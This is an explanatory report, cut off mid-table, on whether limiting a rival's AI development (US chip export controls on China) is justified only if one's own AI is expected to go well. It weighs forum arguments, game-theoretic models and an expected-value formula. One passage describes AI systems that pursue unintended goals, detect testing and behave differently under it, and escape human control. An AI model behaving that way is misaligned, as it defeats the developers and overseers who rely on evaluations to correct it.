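# Is restricting a rival's AI development justified only if one's own is expected to go well?

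## The claim and the restrictions it concerns

The confidence condition is the claim that a country is justified in denying a rival advanced artificial intelligence (AI) only if it expects its own AI to turn out well. It is part of the debate over American export controls, which since October 2022 have limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. When President Donald Trump eased those controls in December 2025, many commentators objected, and some critics of the controls replied that the objection made no sense to them. They argued that controls are reasonable only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) will go well for humanity if it is built in the United States, or in liberal democracies generally, and who is less confident if it is built in China. They added that if superintelligence is close, the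 two countries should be preparing a joint pause, which hostile measures make harder to reach.

Someone can accept the claim without thinking well of the Chinese government. They can believe that the American political system is better than China's and still see no grounds for confidence that either country would build superintelligence safely.

The same question arises for any pair of rivals, so this report uses neutral terms. The restricting side's AI development is its "own project", whether companies or the state run it, and the other side's is the "rival project". A "restriction" is any measure that denies the rival advanced AI or the means to build it. The "lead" is how far one side is ahead, measured in months of progress at the frontier. An "agreement" is a deal between the rivals to pause, cap or jointly manage advanced AI, with a way to check compliance.

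### What it would mean for a project to go badly

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In the worst case, nobody in either country could control the system, so it would matter little which country had developed it.

Misuse is a different failure, in which the AI does what the people controlling it want, but what they want is harmful. A government might use it to crush opposition at home, or a small group might use it to seize power. The risk of misuse depends heavily on who those people are and what constrains them.

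Both dangers depend on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If superintelligence gave its first owner such an advantage, the rest of the world would have to live with that owner's intentions, or with the aims of a system the owner had failed to control. Much of the disagreement about restrictions is about how likely this is and which of the two dangers is more worrying.

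### Three readings of the condition

"Confident that it will go well" is loose wording, and people who accept the claim in one sense may reject it in another.

- On the outright reading, the restricting side must think that its own project will probably end well. Being less dangerous than the rival is not enough.
- On the comparative reading, it must think that its own project would end better than the rival's, even if both are dangerous.
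- On the counterfactual reading, it must think that the restriction itself improves matters, compared with what would happen if it did not impose the restriction.

Suppose an official gives her own country's project a 30 per cent chance of ending well and the rival's a 10 per cent chance. She fails the outright test, because she expects her own country's project to end badly, but she passes the comparative test. She may still fail the counterfactual test, because a restriction might not change which country finishes first, or might make both countries hurry and so lower both chances. An official who gives both projects a 90 per cent chance passes the outright test but fails the comparative one, since she has little reason to care which country finishes first.

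The critics' wording combines the outright and comparative readings, since it requires high confidence in American superintelligence and less confidence in Chinese superintelligence. That makes it a demanding test. The word "only" makes this a necessary condition, so a defender of restrictions can refute the claim as stated without showing that American AI will go well. The defender needs just one sound reason for restricting that holds even if one doubts one's own project. A critic could then turn to the counterfactual reading, which almost everyone in the debate accepts in some form.

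### What a restriction can withhold

Restrictions on a rival's AI development usually target computing power. Training and running an advanced model take enormous numbers of calculations, which developers do on specialised chips that perform many at once. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), these chips contain billions of transistors, only a few companies can make them, and they depend on a type of memory that is itself in short supply. A government can therefore restrict most of the world's supply by regulating a handful of firms. It cannot control the other ingredients of AI in the same way, because ideas and data cross borders in papers and files. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as a belief that chips are the "chokepoint" of AI development, and considers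 it out of date.

A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the controls also cover chip-making tools. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that the American rules even prohibit US persons from supporting advanced chip plants in China. Some essential toolmakers are foreign, which is awkward for Washington. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the scanners that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and 29 per cent of its sales in 2023 went to customers in China.

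Cloud access is a way round both kinds of control. A Chinese company barred from owning a chip can rent time on one in another country's data centre, and the chip never enters China. For years this appeared to be lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose up the list of top importers of advanced American AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, as reported by Nikkei Asia and cited in Singh's *US moves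 to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A restriction can also apply to finished models by controlling access to their weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Weights are harder to police than hardware because they are a file, and many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A developer can also keep its weights private and refuse to serve customers in a given country.

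Even then, a rival can learn from the model's answers through distillation, in which a developer questions a powerful "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on the replies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found the practice in mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). It also reported that distillation is not illegal, cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and does not remove the need for computing power. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, and that China would retaliate against any action taken on this pretext (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation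 claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

The response to distillation has so far come mainly from companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the federal executive had issued no comprehensive policy against it, while Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had added its own technical barriers. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic had also called in July for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with the firms these controls would hold back, so it stands to gain commercially from them.

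China also restricts exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of controlled technologies. Fourteen would be banned from export, and the rest would require a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that most of the proposed rules concern parts of the AI industry. Exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies while the draft is under discussion.

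### American controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, under President Joe Biden. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls the restrictions the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, says they are meant to slow China's AI development, especially for military purposes, and to keep American companies ahead. In 2023 the administration tightened the rules to cover chips that companies such as Nvidia, the dominant American supplier, had designed to fall just below the performance limits.

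The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration also halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

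The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 is much better than the chips allowed under the earlier rules, though it is not Nvidia's best. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May they had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures from a congressional committee and cautions that approvals are not completed sales. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

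Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that strict controls hand the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. Nvidia would earn money from sales to China, and Anthropic would benefit if those sales didn't happen.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule against renting computing power took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, BIS (2026) also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies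 with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold corresponds to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, Alibaba alone had received approval to buy 75,000 chips of the H200 class.

The rule also requires licences, with an exception for American companies, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. It formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this removes the control on model weights, so the United States is now stricter about rented chips and looser about models than the Biden administration had planned.

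The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, as the official name for AI in general, including software that recommends products to shoppers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) quotes a passage about hindering companies in countries of concern from training "advanced SI models". This wording does not show that the government has accepted any view about superintelligence in the sense that matters to the confidence condition.

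Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the committee released its figures that no further chip restrictions were needed. Congress is moving towards more. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was necessary agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported for Bloomberg:

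- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict chip-making tools, including those of ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls extraterritorially.

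None of the three measures was law in early December, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Beijing had already denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The practical dispute in American policy is about how much to withhold from China, not whether to withhold anything. Even at its most permissive, the Trump administration kept back the newest chips. A person might reasonably think that a ban on Blackwell chips is justified only if America's own AI development is expected to go well, but that a rule against smuggling doesn't have to meet that condition.

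### Four positions

Some people hold that a side without good reason to trust its own AI project achieves little by restricting a rival's, and damages the prospects of an agreement. Others think a side may restrict its rival even while it fears its own AI, provided its values and institutions would probably lead to better results. Still others argue that doubts about safety are themselves a reason to restrict, since a larger lead gives a side time to slow down and take care. And some would restrict for reasons of military security or human rights, whatever they expect of superintelligence.

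## The case for requiring confidence in one's own project

The confidence condition comes from a post by alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. He wrote it after the easing of December 2025 and said he was not at all confident in his own view. For a world in which superintelligence may be close, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence may be near.
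2. If it arrives soon, it will probably go badly, whichever country builds it.
3. The right response is an immediate international pause, until people have worked out how to proceed.
4. Competition between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle to a pause, and overcoming it takes trust.
5. Hostile measures use up trust, especially when they concern AI.
6. So restrictions make the best remedy less likely, and only someone who meets the confidence condition has reason to impose them.

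### How well the steps hold up

The argument requires only that superintelligence might arrive soon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that forecast timelines have shortened since then, and that superintelligence could follow quickly once AI matches the best humans.

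If superintelligence is a century away, the argument for a pause loses its urgency. Alesziegler admits that the case for controls is stronger in that world, though he still opposes them because he thinks they weaken the taboo on military aggression. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* reaches a similar policy from the opposite forecast. It suggests that loosening controls may be right because superintelligence might be far off, in which case the main effect of the controls is that American firms lose Chinese customers. These two arguments for easing controls rest on incompatible forecasts, so together they don't make a stronger case.

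The second step is the most contested. Rendall and colleagues explain why many researchers worry about misalignment. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and developers may not find out which goal they have instilled until the system meets a new situation. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. These problems arise whatever the developer's nationality, as the argument requires.

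It doesn't show that superintelligence would *probably* go badly, though. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Alesziegler is more pessimistic and expects superintelligence built before 2050 to go badly regardless of where it comes from. But the argument could still work with the weaker premise that the danger is serious and about equal in both countries. In that case, whether anyone builds superintelligence before the problem is solved matters much more than who builds it first.

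alesziegler's rule of thumb about trust is that it is best never to take a hostile step, second best to withdraw it, and worst to continue it. Someone who works on export control policy objected that the United States suffered the diplomatic damage from the controls years ago, and that lifting them would give up leverage without winning back trust. alesziegler replied that some trust would return, and that America has plenty of leverage over China anyway, while trust is scarce. Whether restrictions have actually harmed negotiations is a separate question.

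Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is worded too strongly. The premises show that a restriction makes a pause less likely. Someone could accept that without being "very confident" in American AI if they thought the benefit of an American lead outweighed it. If a pause was never likely, a restriction does little to reduce its chances, and a modest preference for one's own side might be enough to justify it. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who think a pause is achievable.

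### The suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark has a more drastic reason for thinking that it doesn't matter who wins. He was responding to the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain a clear advantage over its rivals. Tegmark argued that China would respond in kind and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He called this contest a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line" (quoted in an essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis).

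If Tegmark is right, a government gains nothing by making sure that its own side finishes first. The date that matters is when any side first finishes, which depends mainly on the leader. Slowing the runner-up doesn't directly change that date. It might help if the leader then felt safe enough to slow down, or it might do harm if the runner-up responded by taking more risks.

Tegmark's suicide race argument can also support restrictions, which is awkward for their opponents. If finishing the race is fatal for everyone, slowing any competitor is good, and a leader that decides to stop needs the others not to overtake it. Someone who fully accepts the argument could therefore support chip controls on China together with a halt at home. The argument counts against restricting a rival in order to win, but much less against doing so while one's own project has stopped.

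It also depends on the claim that both sides lose if *either* finishes. If a careful developer with a long lead had a fair chance of keeping superintelligence under control, the race would still be very dangerous, but winning would not always be fatal, and it would matter who was ahead and by how much.

Mateusz adds a reason to doubt that winning would be worth much even if the AI stayed under control. He separates four claims that supporters of a race tend to run together:

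- Some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Trying to get it is still America's best bet once other countries' reactions are taken into account.

A person can accept the first two and reject the others. Mateusz is especially doubtful about the third, because being much stronger than an opponent often isn't enough to impose one's will. The United States was far more powerful than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and on his account it failed in all three. He also points out that a race might produce AI that can destabilise civilisation but can't reliably give either country victory, which could leave the rivals in a standoff like the Cold War.

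### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI with human-level general abilities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond by accepting, for the sake of argument, two beliefs that someone must hold to want a race for such AI. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

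**War.** An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it can defeat that power's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might prefer to steal the technology, but then the leader would lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a racing state faces a dilemma, because security tight enough to rule out theft would give the rival a reason to attack.

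They see only three ways out. First, the rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the leader has no need to beat it. Second, the leader might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Third, the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive attack. They suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

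Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if superintelligence would be militarily decisive. It is worse because a system that can defeat the world's armies can also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage also probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since other countries could keep pace or intervene if progress were gradual. Such a leap makes loss of control more likely because it leaves little time to develop methods of control, and those that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Racing adds to the risk by drawing people and money away from safety research.

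**Concentrated power.** A system that could dominate other countries would also let whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, dominate their own. A coup would become much easier, and a project run quickly and in secret would escape the public scrutiny that might prevent one. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided that America keeps its democratic character, but they worry that winning the race would destroy that character. This is a serious problem for people who distrust Chinese superintelligence because of China's government, since their position depends on American institutions surviving once the United States has superintelligence.

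### Why a dangerous race might still happen

None of this shows that a country should hold back unilaterally. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, with a result Washington considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would build superintelligence.

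The same reasoning can apply to a government with very little confidence in its own project. If it were certain that China would otherwise build superintelligence, and regarded that as the worst possible outcome, it would go ahead even with a 70 per cent chance of losing control. This directly challenges the outright reading of the confidence condition.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the comparison omits the option of both countries holding back. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by racing if the other races, but both do best if both hold back. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

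Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores give each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also expect superintelligence projects to be fairly easy to monitor, because they would need enormous data centres and would be distinct from most civilian AI.

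The result depends on the scores, however. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before holding back itself. A government that expects to win safely will give racing a high score, so confidence in one's own project makes agreement harder to reach.

Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument against racing therefore counts against chip controls only insofar as the controls are part of a race or look like one. How the controls look to China matters a great deal in a trust dilemma. If Beijing takes them as a sign that Washington is pursuing superintelligence, it will think American restraint less likely, and may race for that reason.

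### Whether a longer lead makes a pause harder

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled this choice mathematically for two states, a leader and a laggard, that each either race or pause. A state that pauses puts safety ahead of speed. It can still win, but is less likely to if the other races. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has none. The researchers chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of experts.

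The most important quantity is how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be, relative to how good a safe win would be. A value of 2 means the catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. The table applies the paper's formulas to its harshest case, in which losing the race safely is worth nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost above which the laggard will match a pause | Cost above which the leader will pause even if the laggard races | What happens if the cost is 2 |
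|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Both race |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

When the two are level, a cost of 2 puts them in a trust dilemma, where each would pause if it expected the other to, and alesziegler's advice fits well. If one has a moderate lead, the laggard is no longer willing to match a pause, because it is likely to lose unless it takes risks. The leader knows this and races too, and more trust wouldn't change that. So a restriction that widens the gap could prevent a pause that had been possible.

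With a long lead, the leader is safe enough to pause on its own, which is what many supporters of restrictions hope for. The laggard keeps racing but is unlikely to win. Whether a restriction helps or hurts in this model depends on how long a lead it leaves. If the cost is above about 4.2, the laggard will match a pause however far behind it is. If the cost is very low, both states race even when they are level.

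People who think superintelligence could cause human extinction will probably put the cost far above 4.2. But the model depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues see signs that concern is growing, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments later created. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

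The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because the paper is an unreviewed preprint and the two states in its model choose only once. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely.

### Which plan a restriction serves

The forum discussion centered on how likely a pause is. One commenter told alesziegler that most supporters of controls think a joint pause is very unlikely, undesirable or both, and that controls help a lot if there isn't one. The commenter said controls could give the United States slack to work on safety, and expected American superintelligence to be safer and to reflect better values.

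The two of them framed the question using four plans set out by Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, identifies as chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The plans correspond to different amounts of political will:

- **Plan A:** there is enough will for a strong international agreement to slow AI development.
- **Plan B:** there is no such agreement, but the United States secures a lead and uses it to make AI safer.
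- **Plan C:** governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend its own lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** the leading company isn't willing to do that either, and safety depends on a small number of concerned employees.

(The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a separate proposal in 2026 that is also called Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A*, its linchpin is a joint regulatory regime with China.)

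Alesziegler thinks that governments should try Plan A before Plan B. He sees no use for controls in Plans C and D, because he doesn't think it matters there whether the leading company is American or Chinese. He accepts that they could help with Plan B. American companies might defeat their Chinese competitors, and a government that then felt secure could regulate its own industry and offer the world a common set of rules. But he would start with Plan B only if he were really confident it would work, since the consequences of failure could be dire.

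This is a different kind of confidence from the one he began with. A person could doubt that American superintelligence would go well by default and still trust Washington to use a lead wisely, or the reverse.

His alternative is for the United States to first try to negotiate an international framework with China. If China refused, the United States would impose controls and state that the refusal was the reason. He compares this to the sanctions on Russia, which are openly tied to its aggression against Ukraine. China would then know what the controls were for and how to end them. The United States would try to win outright only after a refusal. If the US government doesn't want a deal, he would rather prepare for one and wait for better circumstances than go straight to Plan B.

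The commenter replied that this might be good advice for a president, who can try one plan and then another. Everyone else has to take a position on controls without knowing which plan the government will follow, and different parts of the government may follow different ones. It is unclear how easing controls affects the chances of Plan A, and it probably makes Plans B and C go worse. The commenter also thought waiting had significant drawbacks.

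By the end they had narrowed the dispute to a few points. The commenter thought that Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, that controls would be very useful in both, and that easing them unilaterally would do little to bring about an agreement. Alesziegler didn't think B and C were much more likely than A, didn't see how controls would help with C, and feared that controls would "poison the well" for future negotiations. They agreed that controls would help with Plan B, and Alesziegler said he understood why someone who saw it as the main hope would support them. That is a much less strict requirement than the confidence condition.

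## Comparing expected outcomes with and without a restriction

A short formula combines the quantities on which alesziegler and the commenter disagreed. Readers can also use it to test the confidence condition by entering a high or low estimate of how well their own side's AI will turn out and seeing whether a restriction still looks worthwhile.

### The formula

Score each outcome for the world on a scale from 0, which is as bad as human extinction, to 1, which is about the best that anyone could realistically hope for. A score reflects both the chance that AI stays under control and how good life would be if it did. Five quantities go into the calculation:

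- **q** is the chance that the rivals reach an agreement.
- **D** is the value of an agreement.
- **p** is the chance that one's own project leads if there is no agreement.
- **O** is the value of the outcome if one's own project leads.
- **T** is the value of the outcome if the rival project ("theirs") leads.

The expected value, meaning the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is:

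qD + (1 − q)[pO + (1 − p)T]

The square brackets contain the value of having no agreement, which lies between O and T depending on who is likely to lead. A restriction satisfies the counterfactual reading of the confidence condition if the total is higher with it than without it.

The comparison is between two policies of the same country. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns against confusing this with a comparison between the two countries, because an arms race can increase one side's power over the other while leaving both worse off than before. A restriction may keep China further behind, as intended, and still make the overall outcome worse.

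Suppose that a restriction makes one's own project more likely to lead and an agreement less likely, and changes nothing else. Rearranging the formula shows that it is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × (rise in p) × (O − T) > (fall in q) × (D − N)

q is the chance of agreement before the restriction, and N is the value of no agreement once the restriction is in place. The left side is the gain from leading more often, and the right side is the loss from making an agreement less likely.

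O affects the result only through how much it differs from the other values. If someone became more optimistic and added 0.1 to O, T and D, both sides of the inequality would stay the same. So no value of O is enough by itself to pass or fail the test. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government likewise compares two risks, accepting a 10 per cent risk from its own AI to avoid a 20 per cent risk from its rival's.

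### Five invented cases

The numbers in this table are made up to show how the formula behaves. In every case, the restriction raises p from 0.70 to 0.85. It also lowers q from 0.10 to 0.05, except in the worse-rival case, where q stays at 0.10.

| Invented case | O | T | D | Value without the restriction | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.247 | 0.223 |
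| Pessimist with a worse rival | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.240 |
| Pessimist whose larger lead buys safety | 0.2, rising to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| Optimist about both sides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.808 |

For the optimist, having no agreement is worth 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.71, without the restriction. Including the 10 per cent chance of an agreement, the total is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.71, or 0.734. With the restriction, having no agreement is worth 0.755 and the total is 0.765.

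As critics of chip controls would predict, the optimist expects a better outcome with the restriction, and the plain pessimist expects a worse one.

The pessimist with a worse rival is a counterexample to the confidence condition, because this person expects their own country's project to go badly but still does better with the restriction, since the rival's project would go worse. This result depends on the restriction not changing the chance of agreement, q. If q fell to 0.05 here too, the total would be 0.209, below the 0.220 without the restriction.

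The pessimist whose project becomes safer with a larger lead is a different kind of counterexample. The restriction halves the chance of an agreement, but the added safety more than makes up for that. O would only have to rise from 0.20 to 0.23 for this person to break even. Whether real leads have this effect is disputed, but someone who thinks they do can support restrictions *because* they are worried about their own side's AI.

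For someone who expects both their own side's AI project and the rival's to go well, the restriction still makes the expected outcome slightly worse. Since both projects would go equally well, it hardly matters who leads, so the restriction makes an agreement less likely and brings almost no benefit in return.

Confidence in one's own project is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a restriction. The last case counts against anyone who thinks confidence in American AI is enough to justify controls, but not against the critics, who claimed only that it was necessary. Adding a lower opinion of the rival isn't always enough either. If the person who is optimistic about both sides reduced T from 0.8 to 0.75, the expected outcome would still be worse with the restriction, though only by about 0.001.

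### Why low confidence still matters

There is still a good deal of truth in the confidence condition. Even if the restriction removed any chance of an agreement, the optimist would gain from it, because their expected outcome would rise from 0.734 to 0.755. For the plain pessimist, a fall in the chance of agreement from 10 per cent to below about 8.9 per cent would outweigh the benefit of the larger lead.

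One reason is that the pessimist has much more to gain from an agreement. With the restriction in place, reaching an agreement rather than failing to is worth 0.61 to the pessimist and about 0.20 to the optimist. The pessimist also has less to gain from leading, because their O and T differ by only 0.05, while the optimist's differ by 0.3.

That second difference is partly a result of the scale. If nothing is worse than extinction, T can't go below zero, so the gap between O and T can't be larger than O. Someone who values their own side's success at 0.2 can't think it more than 0.2 better than the rival's. Even if this person expected the rival's project to kill everyone, a restriction that halved the chance of agreement would slightly lower their expected outcome, from 0.206 to 0.202.

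Some people think some fates are worse than extinction, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. For them, T can be negative and the ceiling disappears. In this example, a T of −0.04 would be enough to make the restriction worthwhile. So two people may disagree about chip controls because they disagree about whether permanent oppression would be worse than extinction, even if neither has mentioned it.

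The pessimist's verdict also depends on expecting an agreement to turn out well. Setting D at 0.8 and O at 0.2 assumes that safe superintelligence is achievable if people take enough time over it, or that the world would do well without it. A gloomier pessimist might think that an agreement would only delay the same disaster. If D were 0.3, the restriction would come out slightly ahead, by 0.198 to 0.197. alesziegler's argument for a pause therefore depends on some optimism about what a pause would achieve, as well as a low opinion of both countries' projects.

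The formula connects the three readings of the confidence condition. If a restriction affects only p, it is worthwhile whenever O is greater than T, which is the comparative reading and close to the forum commenter's position. If the restriction seriously reduces the chance of agreement, and a larger lead doesn't improve safety, people with a low O will nearly always reject it, and the outright reading becomes a decent rule of thumb. So alesziegler's version is a reasonable approximation for someone who shares his fears about negotiations, but it isn't a general principle.

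### Restrictions in a close race

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) use expected value to argue against racing when the rivals are close. The Chinese company DeepSeek had caused alarm in America by releasing r1, a model that matched some of the best American ones, and many commentators took this as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib thought it unclear whether China had caught up, but argued that if it had, the sensible response was to race less.

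Their analogy is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who has to run the full distance, may as well run. Two runners both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race if they can, giving up the prize to avoid the risk of being shot.

The formula partly supports this. An optimist whose side is 90 per cent likely to lead values having no agreement at 0.77, so an agreement worth 0.95 would improve on it by 0.18. If the two sides are equally likely to lead, having no agreement is worth 0.65 and the improvement is 0.30, so each percentage point of the chance of agreement is worth two-thirds more. Goldstein and Salib add that a close race makes both triumph and ruin likely, which should worry any country that dislikes risk. The formula leaves out this dislike of risk, because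 it gives an even chance of 0 or 1 the same value as a certain 0.5.

They also give D a high value. They think most of the benefits of advanced AI, such as economic growth and cures for diseases, don't require either country to dominate the other. They suggest a joint American and Chinese frontier AI laboratory, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue from its profits, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at about the same time.

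A restriction isn't necessarily worth less in a close race. The model by Roussel and colleagues calculates each side's chance of winning from the gap in their capabilities. Starting from level, equal gains in capability raise one side's chance from 50 per cent to 73, then 88, then 95. If a restriction widens the gap by a fixed amount, it therefore changes each side's chance of winning most when the rivals are level.

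Goldstein and Salib reply that AI competition may have "momentum". If AI speeds up economic growth or further AI research, each step ahead may be worth more than the one before. Rivals who are nearly tied then gain least from pushing ahead, and each can cancel out the other's effort by matching it.

Which description is right depends on what the leader wins. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it matters who gets there first, but hardly by how much. The margin matters a lot if the benefits build up gradually. Unlike ordinary investment, a restriction can take away the chips that the rival would use to match the leader's effort.

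### niplav's model of racing and ceding

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a better-known attempt to use real estimates. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. niplav was tired of arguments in which neither person gave numbers, and wrote the post partly to get others to state theirs.

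The model is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, repeats this many thousands of times and averages the results. The simulation compares racing with ceding the race to China completely. In the model, a country that cedes still works on safety and shares what it learns.

The table gives the average of each input. Values are on a scale where extinction is 0 and a joint international project that goes well is 1. The last column is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving.

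| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
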